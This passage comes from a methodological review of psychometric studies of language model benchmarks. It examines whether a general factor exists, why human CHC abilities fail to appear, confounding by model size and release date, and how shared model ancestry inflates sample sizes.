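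One of the six benchmarks, IFEval, bears on process overlap theory. It tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as ending its reply with an exact phrase. If following instructions were the main bottleneck behind all the scores, IFEval should have one of the highest loadings on the general factor. Its loading was 0.59, well below the 0.95 to 0.98 of the two broadest benchmarks, and its correlation with a test of multi-step reasoning was slightly negative after accounting for the general factor. This is only weak evidence against the bottleneck, because most questions in the other benchmarks were multiple choice and required little instruction-following.

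The general factor also seems to appear at the difficult end. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions that its developers chose because language models could not answer them reliably. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE’s Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 of its questions across eight subject areas. Their headline figure is an omega coefficient of 0.998, which they interpret as the share of common variance that belongs to a single general factor. They calculated it from the loadings in a one-factor model:

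ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)]

This formula has no term for a second factor, so it cannot detect one. Its value also approaches 1 as questions are added, almost regardless of their quality. If all 428 questions had a loading of just 0.3, omega would still be 0.98. Omega is 0.936 for engineering (18 questions) and 0.994 for biology and medicine (122 questions), which fits this explanation.

Their other checks are more informative. Once the general factor's effect was subtracted, pairs of questions from the same subject correlated about as much as pairs from different subjects (−0.462 and −0.466 on average). Subject labels accounted for only 3.5% of the variance in the three main dimensions along which the questions differed. So a model's chemistry score on this exam probably adds little information beyond its total score. However, the models answered only 17% of the questions correctly on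 average, and with so many wrong answers and lucky guesses, real differences between subjects would be hard to see. The exam also groups questions by academic subject, and CHC theory doesn't treat chemistry and physics as separate broad abilities in people.

*IQ Test for LLMs* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) does not settle whether language models have a general factor. The researchers gave 44 tasks to 60 models and found eight factors, which they call skills. They used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated. Tests can still correlate, because each may load on several factors. For example, if one test has loadings of 0.9 and 0.3 on two uncorrelated factors and another has 0.3 and 0.9, the tests correlate 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.54. Varimax spreads whatever all the tests have in common over the eight skills, so finding eight is not evidence against a general factor.

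The eight skills barely changed when Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models. Using the skills and the results of 12 models on a new task, the researchers could predict the other models' scores with an average correlation above 0.85, provided the task resembled those already in the battery. But the skills do not look like human abilities. One combines competition mathematics with judging summaries of stories, and two tests of whether one sentence follows from another belong to different skills. Language models proposed the skills' names and the researchers refined them, so a name like "social and ethical judgment" is only a suggestion of what the skill covers.

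### What happened to the human abilities

Ilić and Gignac planned to test a CHC model in which a general factor sits above four broad abilities, each measured by its own three tests. The model gave no interpretable solution. For two of the four abilities, the estimated variance not explained by the general factor was negative, which is impossible.

Averaging their published correlations by group shows what went wrong:

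| Ability | Average correlation among its three tests | Average correlation with the other nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Quantitative knowledge | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Reading and writing | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Domain-specific knowledge | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The fluid reasoning tests fail Campbell and Fiske's requirement because they correlate more with the other tests than with one another. HellaSwag correlates 0.95 with Winogrande, which is supposed to measure reading, but only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid reasoning tests. The reading tests come closer to meeting the requirement, but they correlate slightly more with the knowledge tests (0.93) than with one another (0.91).

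These averages also give a rough estimate of the correlation between the abilities themselves. The fluid reasoning tests correlate 0.74 on average with the knowledge tests. Dividing this by √(0.55 × 0.98), to correct for the imperfect correlations among tests within each group, gives about 1.01. The maximum possible correlation is 1, so the data do not support treating fluid reasoning and knowledge as two separate abilities.

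Ilić and Gignac instead report a model that they developed after seeing the data. They first tried one factor and then two, and neither fitted. They then specified a general factor for all 12 tests and a narrower factor for the knowledge and reading tests. They also allowed extra links between HellaSwag and Winogrande, between the two history tests, and between two of the mathematics tests. This model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089. It is a reasonable description of the 591 language models, but its good fit is not a successful prediction, because they chose its structure to suit the same scores.

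A Japanese study had an even worse result. *LLMの知能は人間と同様の構造を持つか？* ("Does the intelligence of LLMs have the same structure as that of humans?"; Han, 九門 and 谷中, 2026) tested 88 openly available models on 54 tasks, including 21 from AGIEval, a collection of admission and qualification exams, and 27 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. The researchers assigned each task to one of the four abilities that Ilić and Gignac had used. They also built a data-driven model, which clustered the tasks by their scores without using any theory of human abilities.

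| Model | Scores it had to explain | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHC | All 54 tasks | 0.462 | 0.219 |
| CHC | AGIEval tasks only | 0.744 | 0.264 |
| CHC | BIG-Bench Hard tasks only | 0.636 | 0.244 |
| Data-driven | All 54 tasks | 0.757 | 0.150 |
| Data-driven | AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard averaged, other benchmarks as before | 0.984 | 0.112 |

A CFI of 0.462 is a very poor fit, but the data-driven model also fitted the 54 tasks badly, even though it was derived from the very scores it had to explain. This makes the low CFI much weaker evidence that language models lack the human set of abilities. Han and colleagues found that many of the subtasks were too hard for any of the language models they tested. If every model fails a task, its scores reflect almost nothing but chance, which no theory can explain.

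The sample was also small for so many tasks. The 54 tasks have 1,431 correlations between them, and with only 88 language models, each correlation is estimated imprecisely. With so little data, even a correct statistical model tends to appear to fit poorly.

### Models, benchmarks or labels?

The failure to recover the human abilities has three possible explanations. Language models may really have a different structure, the benchmarks may be too poor to show any structure clearly, or researchers may have assigned benchmarks to the wrong abilities.

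The labels are part of the problem. Researchers disagree about which ability some benchmarks test. Ilić and Gignac classify HellaSwag as a test of fluid reasoning, while Burnell and colleagues classify it as a test of domain knowledge. Ilić and Gignac also put GSM8K under fluid reasoning, but Han and colleagues put it under quantitative knowledge, which is a different broad ability in CHC theory. Han and colleagues put questions about English reading passages under fluid reasoning, along with a version that leaves out the passages, and they put sorting words into alphabetical order under reading.

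A rough test using the correlations that Ilić and Gignac published suggests that bad labels are only part of the problem. The test moves HellaSwag in with the reading and knowledge tests, and the other two fluid reasoning tests in with the three of quantitative knowledge, since all five are about mathematics. The seven language and knowledge tests then correlate 0.91 with one another on average, which is a very clear cluster. The five mathematics tests don't form a cluster, because their average correlation is 0.64 both with one another and with the other seven. Relabelling therefore removes the strangest result but leaves one group instead of the four human abilities.

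Part of what remains is noise. Two of the mathematics tests have reliabilities of only 0.72 and 0.74. After correcting every correlation for reliability, the mathematics tests correlate 0.75 with one another and 0.71 with the rest, a weak cluster. Three of them also had average scores of 31 to 33%, not far above the 25% that a model would get by guessing among four answers. (The lowest correlation in the whole table, 0.35, is between two of these three, and both consist of questions from the same elementary mathematics section of MMLU.)

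Han and colleagues' results point more strongly to the benchmarks. When they replaced the AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard tasks with two averages, the data-driven model's CFI rose from 0.757 to 0.984. Averaging reduces the influence of tasks that no model could solve, but it also leaves far fewer correlations to explain, which makes a good fit easier. The researchers interpreted the three resulting factors as specialised knowledge, reasoning and common sense, and thought they resembled three of the CHC abilities.

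Averaging also makes the scores useless for testing CHC theory. The AGIEval average mixes chemistry, law, geography, logic and mathematics, and no broad human ability corresponds to that mixture. So although the averaged data fit well, they cannot show whether the abilities are separate.

Language is another complication, because much of AGIEval is in Chinese and language models differ in how much Chinese text they trained on. Han and colleagues also tested a model based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals such as remembering, understanding and applying. On AGIEval it reached a CFI of 0.983, against 0.744 for the CHC model. But the Bloom model covered only nine of the AGIEval tasks, none of them in Chinese, while the CHC model covered all 21. The Bloom model's better fit is therefore little reason to prefer Bloom's taxonomy.

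The study that most directly addresses human abilities has a similar difficulty. In *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected the scores of more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into six abilities and 11 sub-abilities, then checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in a similar order. They measured this with Spearman's r, which compares ranks rather than scores. They then converted r into a distance, √(2(1 − r)), which is zero when two benchmarks rank the models identically, and grouped benchmarks that were close together.

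Among 52 models with fewer than 10 billion weights, some benchmarks with the same label were closely related. Two mathematics benchmarks correlated 0.86, two programming benchmarks correlated 0.78, and six exam-style benchmarks fell into one group. But three summarising benchmarks fell into three different groups. SIQA, which tests knowledge of sensible behaviour in social situations, correlated only 0.20 with HellaSwag and 0.06 with PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, although all three were labelled "commonsense reasoning". The groups were also different among 30 models with 10 to 20 billion weights. The knowledge benchmarks, which were split between two groups in the smaller models, fell into one group, and the reading benchmarks split into separate groups.

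Zan and colleagues conclude that abilities which go together in people can be nearly unrelated in models. The second half of that conclusion is fair for these benchmarks, but the first half has no support in the study. The "human" classification came from surveys of language-model research and from the benchmarks' own descriptions, not from any analysis of how people perform. The paper offers no evidence that people who are good at summarising Chinese scientific papers are also good at summarising English news, or that a person's score on SIQA would predict their score on PIQA. (It is also inconsistent about its own results, listing the application of knowledge among the stable abilities in its introduction and rejecting it later.)

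Some findings suggest that the models themselves differ from people. The language modelling factor in Burnell and colleagues has no obvious counterpart in CHC theory, and instruction training seems to move it and reasoning in opposite directions. Developers can give this training to one model and not another, and people do not vary in anything quite like it. This is a good reason to expect model scores to show some factors that human scores lack, but a much weaker reason to think that model scores lack the human factors.

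Reading and knowledge, which merge in language models, are also closely related in humans. Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two abilities correlated 0.91. The missing fluid reasoning factor is not clearly a difference from humans, because in people that factor is often hard to separate from *g*. Ilić and Gignac do not claim this parallel, because their tests of fluid reasoning were poor and none used the picture puzzles that psychologists prefer.

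None of these studies gave the same battery to people, so we cannot tell whether the CHC model failed because of the language models or because of the tests. The same 12 or 54 tests might fail to separate the four abilities in people too. A better experiment would start with tests that already separate those abilities in people, adjust their difficulty so that language models solve some items but not all, and give them to both groups. If the expected clusters then appeared in people but not in language models, the labels and benchmarks would no longer plausibly explain the CHC model's failure.

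## Whether the general factor is more than model size and release date

The general factors in these studies come from samples that mix very different language models. A model's size is usually measured by its number of weights, called the parameter count, which ranged from 410 million to 530 billion in Burnell and colleagues' sample. Since larger and newer models do better on nearly every benchmark, the general factor might reflect little more than size and release date.

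### How mixed samples make unrelated skills correlate

Suppose eight models take a translation test and an arithmetic test:

| | Translation and arithmetic scores |
|---|---|
| Four small models | 30 and 30, 30 and 50, 50 and 30, 50 and 50 |
| Four large models | 70 and 70, 70 and 90, 90 and 70, 90 and 90 |

The two tests do not correlate among the small models or among the large ones. Across all eight models they correlate at 0.80, because the large models beat the small ones on both. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15, which is one reason psychologists compare children with others of the same age.

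Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which compares the order of the models rather than their scores. It warns that such correlations depend on which models each benchmark covers. The METR Time Horizons benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any other benchmark would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so other benchmarks could more easily rank them differently.

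A partial correlation estimates how strongly two tests would correlate among models of the same size:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛr₂ₛ) / √[(1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with size. If the tests correlate 0.64 with each other and 0.70 with size, the result is (0.64 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.29.

### The evidence that size matters

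*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides some of the clearest evidence. It applies principal component analysis to benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families (sets of related models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2). This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those of a factor model, because principal component analysis does not separate the variance that tests share from noise.

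Ruan and colleagues compared these components with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. They estimated it as 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the small pieces of text the model trains on. Within a family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

first component = θ × log(compute) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some families gain more from the same compute. The line explained more than 90% of the variance within each family, but families of open models usually come in only three to five sizes, and a line can easily fit so few points. Still, models in a family share most of their design and training methods, so comparing them is fairly close to an experiment that changes only scale.

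The researchers called these relations observational scaling laws because they derived them from existing models instead of training new ones. They also showed that the components could predict GPT-4's results on multi-step agent tasks from the results of weaker models.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the main follow-up, found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of about 7,000 models, using six benchmarks. The first three components captured about 95% of the variance, but only the first clearly rose with compute. In the earlier 2024 study, the second and third had generally risen with compute too. This difference may be because the 2024 study covered models trained only to predict text, while the 2026 study covered models trained further on instructions and problems. This extra training changes scores without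 changing the compute estimate.

### Removing parameter count from the scores

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, tested whether the general factor only reflects model size. Kearns used scores on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks for 4,395 models from Hugging Face's public rankings. Parameter count explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in each task's scores.

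The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48, three-quarters of its original value, after Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's parameter count from its actual score. A few pairs of tasks then correlated slightly negatively. The partial correlation formula gives roughly the same average if size accounts for 31% of the variance in every task.

Kearns then built what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model, in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores:

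ability *k* of model *j* = wₖ × log(nⱼ) + uₖⱼ

adjusted score of model *j* on task *i* = Σₖ λᵢₖ × (ability *k* of model *j*) + eᵢⱼ

Here nⱼ is the parameter count, wₖ is the effect of size on ability *k*, and uₖⱼ is the part of the ability that size does not explain. The loadings λᵢₖ and the error eᵢⱼ are defined as in any factor model. This one has five abilities.

The adjusted score allows for guessing and the limits of a percentage scale. Apart from two constants for each task, it equals log[(score − c) / (1 − score)], where c is the score from pure guessing. On a two-choice task, scores of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99 become −1.39, 1.39 and 3.89, so going from 0.90 to 0.99 counts almost as much as going from 0.60 to 0.90.

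In an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, the dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured capabilities model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was "illusory", a proxy for model size.

The thesis's results do not support this conclusion. The comparison changes both the adjustment of the scores and the inclusion of size. Kearns also fitted a model with adjusted scores but without size, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. The adjustment therefore split the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. The new factors were also still related to size, which explained 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three largest, compared with 47% in the earlier dominant factor. The model also allows its factors to correlate, so they could still share a general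 factor.

The fit measures are split as well. For the adjusted scores, they were:

| Measure | Better if | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|---|
| χ² | Lower | 1,547 | 2,127 |
| CFI | Higher | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| RMSEA | Lower | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR | Lower | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| AIC | Lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| BIC | Lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |

The SRMR is the typical gap between the correlations that the model implies and the observed ones. The AIC and BIC improve when a model makes the data more likely and worsen when it has extra parameters. Both are better with size included, as expected, since size helps to predict scores. The other four measures are better without it. With size included, the model must also reproduce the correlations between size and all 19 tasks through only five abilities, which it does imperfectly.

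Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time and estimating abilities from the other 18. Kearns fitted the relation between those abilities and the hidden task on the lowest 80% of scores, then used it to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured capabilities model and 1.473 for a version of observational scaling laws. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. Parameter count alone had a much larger error, 3.561, which is good evidence that scores on different tasks share something that parameter count does not capture.

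### Parameter count is only part of scale

The general factor could still reflect scale, because parameter count doesn't measure how much text a model trains on. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 15 times as much compute, by the compute formula, as one of the same size trained on 1 trillion. Parameter count also doesn't measure the quality of the text or anything developers do after the first stage of training.

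Models of the same size can have very different scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% of models with 13 billion parameters would exceed. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, this score rose from 3% to 94% on a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Controlling for an incomplete measure of scale removes too little of the correlation between tests. In the earlier example, two tests each correlated 0.70 with parameter count, which left a partial correlation of 0.29. If parameter count correlates 0.90 with true scale and is related to the scores only through it, each test correlates 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78 with true scale, and the partial correlation falls to 0.09. The 0.48 that remained in Kearns's data may likewise be too high as an estimate for models of equal scale.

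### Removing release date

Developers of the leading models usually do not publish parameter counts, so studies of those models use release date instead. Krakauer compiled scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half were missing. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variance.

Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. After Krakauer removed a straight-line trend over time, the first component still captured 77% of the variance. All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with an average of 0.82 before the adjustment, but that figure comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For these five, the first component captured 90% before the adjustment, which implies an average correlation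 of about 0.87, so the drop was larger than the paper suggests.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor rose and then fell, based on four benchmarks in four periods:

| Period | Models | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

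Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, including the arrival of models such as OpenAI's o1 that reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but samples of three to eight models are too small to show it.

To check how large the components could be by chance, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation. In the seven analyses with enough models, the real first component always exceeded the level reached in 5% of shuffles, and the second never did. The last period could not be checked because it had only four models for four benchmarks. But with seven models, 5% of shuffles produced a first component of at least 64%, which is the real figure for the last period, and smaller samples produce large components more easily. The 64% is therefore not good evidence of any general factor in that period, including a weaker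 one.

A real fall could also be due to ceiling effects. The leading models were by then close to the maximum score on several benchmarks, so noise probably made up more of the remaining variance and weakened the correlations.

A larger study, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), supports a partial role for release date. Zhu analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.) Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variance in scores on that factor. Adjusting every benchmark for release date reduced the factor's share to 59.6%.

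Adjusting for release date lowered the general factor's share of variance by 14.9 points, just short of the 15 that Zhu had specified in advance. Zhu notes that the share would have collapsed if the factor were only a shared trend over time. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, and the fall was 24.1 points when each model, rather than each configuration, had one entry. The size of the date effect is therefore very uncertain, but a standard test based on random data found one factor both before and after the adjustment.

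For 58 configurations with known training compute, adjusting for date alone reduced the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute reduced it by only 9.3. This is more likely because the share is an unstable measure in a sample of this size than because newer models also tend to be larger, as Zhu suggests. Zhu's explanation would account for compute making little further difference, but not for the smaller reduction.

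### Evidence of a second dimension

If models differed only in size and release date, their scores would vary along little more than one dimension. Epoch AI's 2025 *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second dimension. The first component captured about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second was borderline when compared with random data. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models.

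The pattern matches Anthropic's emphasis on agentic coding, so a developer's priorities seem to affect its models' scores beyond their general level. *BenchScope* (2026) similarly found that the second component within BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, separated models that specialise in code from general-purpose ones, although it captured only 3.8% of the variance. Given one model of each kind, the component would put them in the right order 94% of the time. *BenchScope* adds that the meaning of such components changes as new model families appear.

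Zhu also found indirect evidence. Four of the twelve benchmarks stand in for paid work, such as handling banking requests. The average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variance in these four, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear, and three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better. However, the average predicted better than the three factors when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

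Krakauer's evidence is weaker. After removing the first component from the five benchmarks, the average correlation between them was −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign that improving one ability comes at the expense of others. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its own average on some benchmarks must then be below it on others. With five benchmarks of similar spread, this alone makes the average correlation −0.25. Competition mathematics still correlated clearly with graduate-level science (0.59), as did school mathematics with programming (0.53). These correlations might reflect real narrower abilities, but the second component was never larger than expected by chance.

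### Whether size is a confound or a cause

Controlling for model size makes sense if size is a nuisance that distorts the correlations. But larger networks may be better at reasoning in general, in which case size is a cause of general ability and controlling for it removes part of what researchers want to measure. Similarly, age explains most of the difference in knowledge between five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds, but the difference is still real. Zhu makes the same point about release date, since newer models benefit from better data and training methods.

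This is a good reply to the claim that the general factor is illusory. The comparisons within families also give it better support than any proposed single cause of human *g* has, because developers can choose a model's size and measure how its scores change.

The reply does much less to show that models have one general ability, because size could improve many separate abilities at once, as in the example of translation and arithmetic. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI regards the second component as slight evidence for the contingent case, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional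 at advanced mathematics.

The two cases do differ in one prediction about size. If size affects scores only through a single ability, a test's correlation with size should be proportional to its loading on that ability. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, should have correlations with size in a ratio of three to two. Large departures from this pattern would mean size also affects narrower abilities directly.

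Human *g* appears among adults of the same age, so the closest parallel would be a general factor among models with similar compute and release dates. Krakauer analyzed eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the closest match on date, and their first component captured 92% of the variance. But Krakauer did not hold size or compute constant, so differences in scale could explain much of that variance.

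## Which models count as the examinee population

The correlation between two abilities depends on the population being measured, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of mixed ages. Psychologists therefore decide whom a test is for before they build it. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) describe a personality test for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and point out that nobody would use the SAT, an American university admission test, to assess young children.

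Researchers who study language models usually use whichever models have scores on a public website as their examinees. This does not settle what counts as one examinee or how many of the examinees are separate cases.

### What counts as one examinee

Among people, each person is one examinee. With language models there are several candidates, and the meaning of a correlation changes with the choice:

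| Unit | What differs between examinees | What a positive correlation between two tests means |
|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | Size, design and training | Models that do better on one test do better on the other |
| Training checkpoint (a copy of the weights from partway through training) | Amount of training so far | Both skills improve over the same training |
| Model with a prompt or persona | Instructions | Instructions that help on one test help on the other |
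| Model with tools | Tools and the software that runs the model | Tools that help on one test help on the other |
| Model family | A developer's data and methods | Families that do better on one test do better on the other |

Checkpoints resemble children of different ages, so scores on almost any two tests would correlate across them.

Personas can make test scores correlate even when all the scores come from one model. Suppose researchers tell a model to answer as 100 different characters, from a careless ten-year-old to a professor. If the model follows these instructions, the professor will outscore the child on both vocabulary and arithmetic, so the two tests will correlate strongly. That correlation mostly reflects what the training text contains about how such people differ. Tools can remove a correlation. Giving models a calculator eliminates most of the differences in their arithmetic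 scores, and with them any correlation between arithmetic and vocabulary.

Some researchers therefore define the unit narrowly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a "deployed model configuration", meaning a model together with its prompt and its sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks words. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 leading models on programming tasks in a game engine. It attributes every result to the model plus one fixed scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and stops it after 300 seconds.

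For a comparison with people, the best unit is probably a set of weights under one fixed configuration, since people also take a test under one set of instructions. Running the same configuration again does not add an examinee. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings from one model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. In *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with 225 short scenarios, counting every run as a separate case would have raised the number of cases to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

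### Galton's problem

Different sets of weights are often not independent either, because most developers start from an existing model. They fine-tune it (train it further on new data), quantise it (store its weights less precisely) or merge it with others by averaging their weights. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of one base model, Qwen 2.5-7B. If that base model is good at mathematics and poor at history, most of its descendants probably are too, and a researcher who treats the models as independent will count the same pattern many times.

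Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) traces it to 1889, when Francis Galton raised it about comparisons between cultures. Two societies may have the same customs because they share ancestors or because one copied the other, so they are not separate evidence that the customs tend to occur together. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein made the same point about species. Related species resemble each other, so statistical tests that assume independence make correlations look more certain than they are.

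Ancestry can also change what a correlation means. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) reports that, among 1,182 human languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39 if every language counts as independent. But the correlation was 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. So a language with more speakers than its relatives does not tend to have more sounds, and Jäger concludes that something else, probably geography and historical accident, produced the pattern between families.

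The same could be true of language models. If a share s of the variance in each of two tests lies between families, the overall correlation is a weighted average:

overall correlation = s × (correlation between families) + (1 − s) × (correlation within families)

Suppose s, the share of each test's variance that lies between model families, is 0.76. A correlation of 0.90 between families and 0.20 within them then gives an overall correlation of 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found across their 12 tests. But 0.70 between families and 0.82 within them also gives 0.73. In the second case, a model that beats its close relatives at arithmetic will probably beat them at reading too, while in the first case its lead in arithmetic is little help in predicting this.

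### How many independent models a sample contains

Survey researchers have a rough formula for this problem, because they often interview several people from the same neighbourhood. If n models fall into families of m, and r is the correlation between the scores of models in the same family, then the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent models. The denominator is called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the approximation to Leslie Kish's work from 1965, and defines r as the share of the variance that lies between groups.

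If 600 models come from 20 families of 30 and the within-family correlation is 0.76, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.76 = 23.04, and the effective sample size is 600 / 23.04, or about 26. The 600 models therefore provide little more information than one model from each family would. An observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.56 with 600 independent models, but from 0.14 to 0.74 with 26.

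The formula applies to averages, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using its result in other calculations is only a heuristic. For the correlation between two tests that are in fact unrelated, r should be the product of their within-family correlations. If both are 0.76, r is 0.58, and the 600 models are equivalent to about 34 independent models.

A within-family correlation of 0.76 is plausible for leading models. Turkel and colleagues estimate that 79% of the variance in ability among their 13 models lies between provider families and 21% between versions within a family. By the formula, the 13 models count as about five independent ones. But the models come from only four families (Claude, Gemini, GPT and GLM), so the 95% interval for the 79% estimate, 71% to 87%, seems too narrow. Turkel and colleagues call the analysis a diagnostic.

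Model families are not independent of each other either. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers train their models on much of the same web text, and that newer models also train on text that older models wrote. Like borrowing between languages, these links do not appear in a family tree.

### How studies have handled ancestry

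Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and used a clustering method to group redundant ones, which left 2,680. Three months later, 264 of these had disappeared from the website, and one more was a duplicate under a differently capitalised name, so 2,415 remained. From these they drew two smaller samples. For one, they judged uniqueness from each model's name and size, which left 1,599. For the other, they counted two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and their names differed by no more than 20 single-character edits. This left 591 models, which they used in their main analysis.

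Their results were much the same in all three samples, so near-duplicates probably did not create the general factor. But the rule does little about shared ancestry, because two models descended from the same base both stay in if their names are long and quite different. It can also remove unrelated models, since any name of up to 20 characters can be turned into any other in at most 20 edits. The median model in the final sample has 7.24 billion parameters, the same as Mistral 7B, a popular base model, so many of the 591 models may well descend from it.

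In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed scores on six benchmarks for more than 4,000 entries in Hugging Face's public rankings. Many of the entries are fine-tunes, merges or quantised copies of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and say that it makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the factor structure towards the dominant model families.

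They divided the variance in scores by source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, contributors for about 9%, architecture for 4%, and deployment type (such as base or chat model) for 2%. Combinations of these and noise accounted for the rest. Benchmark difficulty does not distinguish one model from another, and without it the contributors' share is about 15%. "Contributor" here covers where an entry came from and how well its makers documented it, so it partly stands in for undisclosed training data and methods.

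Hardy and colleagues also measured how consistent the benefit of size is across these groups:

slope reliability = β² / (β² + variance of the slope between groups)

Here β is the average effect of a tenfold increase in parameters. Its reliability was 0.53 for raw scores, which means the effect of size varied too much for the average to be a good guide. For the general factor, the reliability was 0.97 after controlling for contributor and type of training. The paper notes that the two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different statistical models. Size had an effect of 0.52 on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, compared with 1.05 on the general factor and almost nothing on the other specific factors. This is some evidence that size improves knowledge directly as well as through a general ability, although the reliability of the MMLU-Pro effect was only 0.57.

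These controls are better than removing models with similar names, but they have two gaps. First, in the analysis of size, contributors count as separate groups even if they fine-tune the same base model. Second, Hardy and colleagues chose the factor structure, a general factor plus one for each benchmark, in an earlier step that did not adjust for contributors.

### Measuring relatedness from what models write

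Developers often do not disclose what a model descends from, so several groups have tried to infer it from the model's output. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. They gave each model 128 short pieces of unfinished text, asked for 32 continuations of each, and compared the first four characters. The similarity of two models is

S = Σp₁p₂ / √(Σp₁² × Σp₂²)

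where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions in which the two models produce each continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all the texts. Suppose there is one text with two possible continuations. If one model chooses them 80% and 20% of the time and another 60% and 40%, the similarity is 0.56 / √(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.94.

The method exactly reconstructed the known family tree of five Mistral descendants, and mostly grouped 111 open and 45 closed models into their real families. It mixed together the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, which come from different organisations but trained on versions of the same web text, so these apparent mistakes may reflect shared training data.

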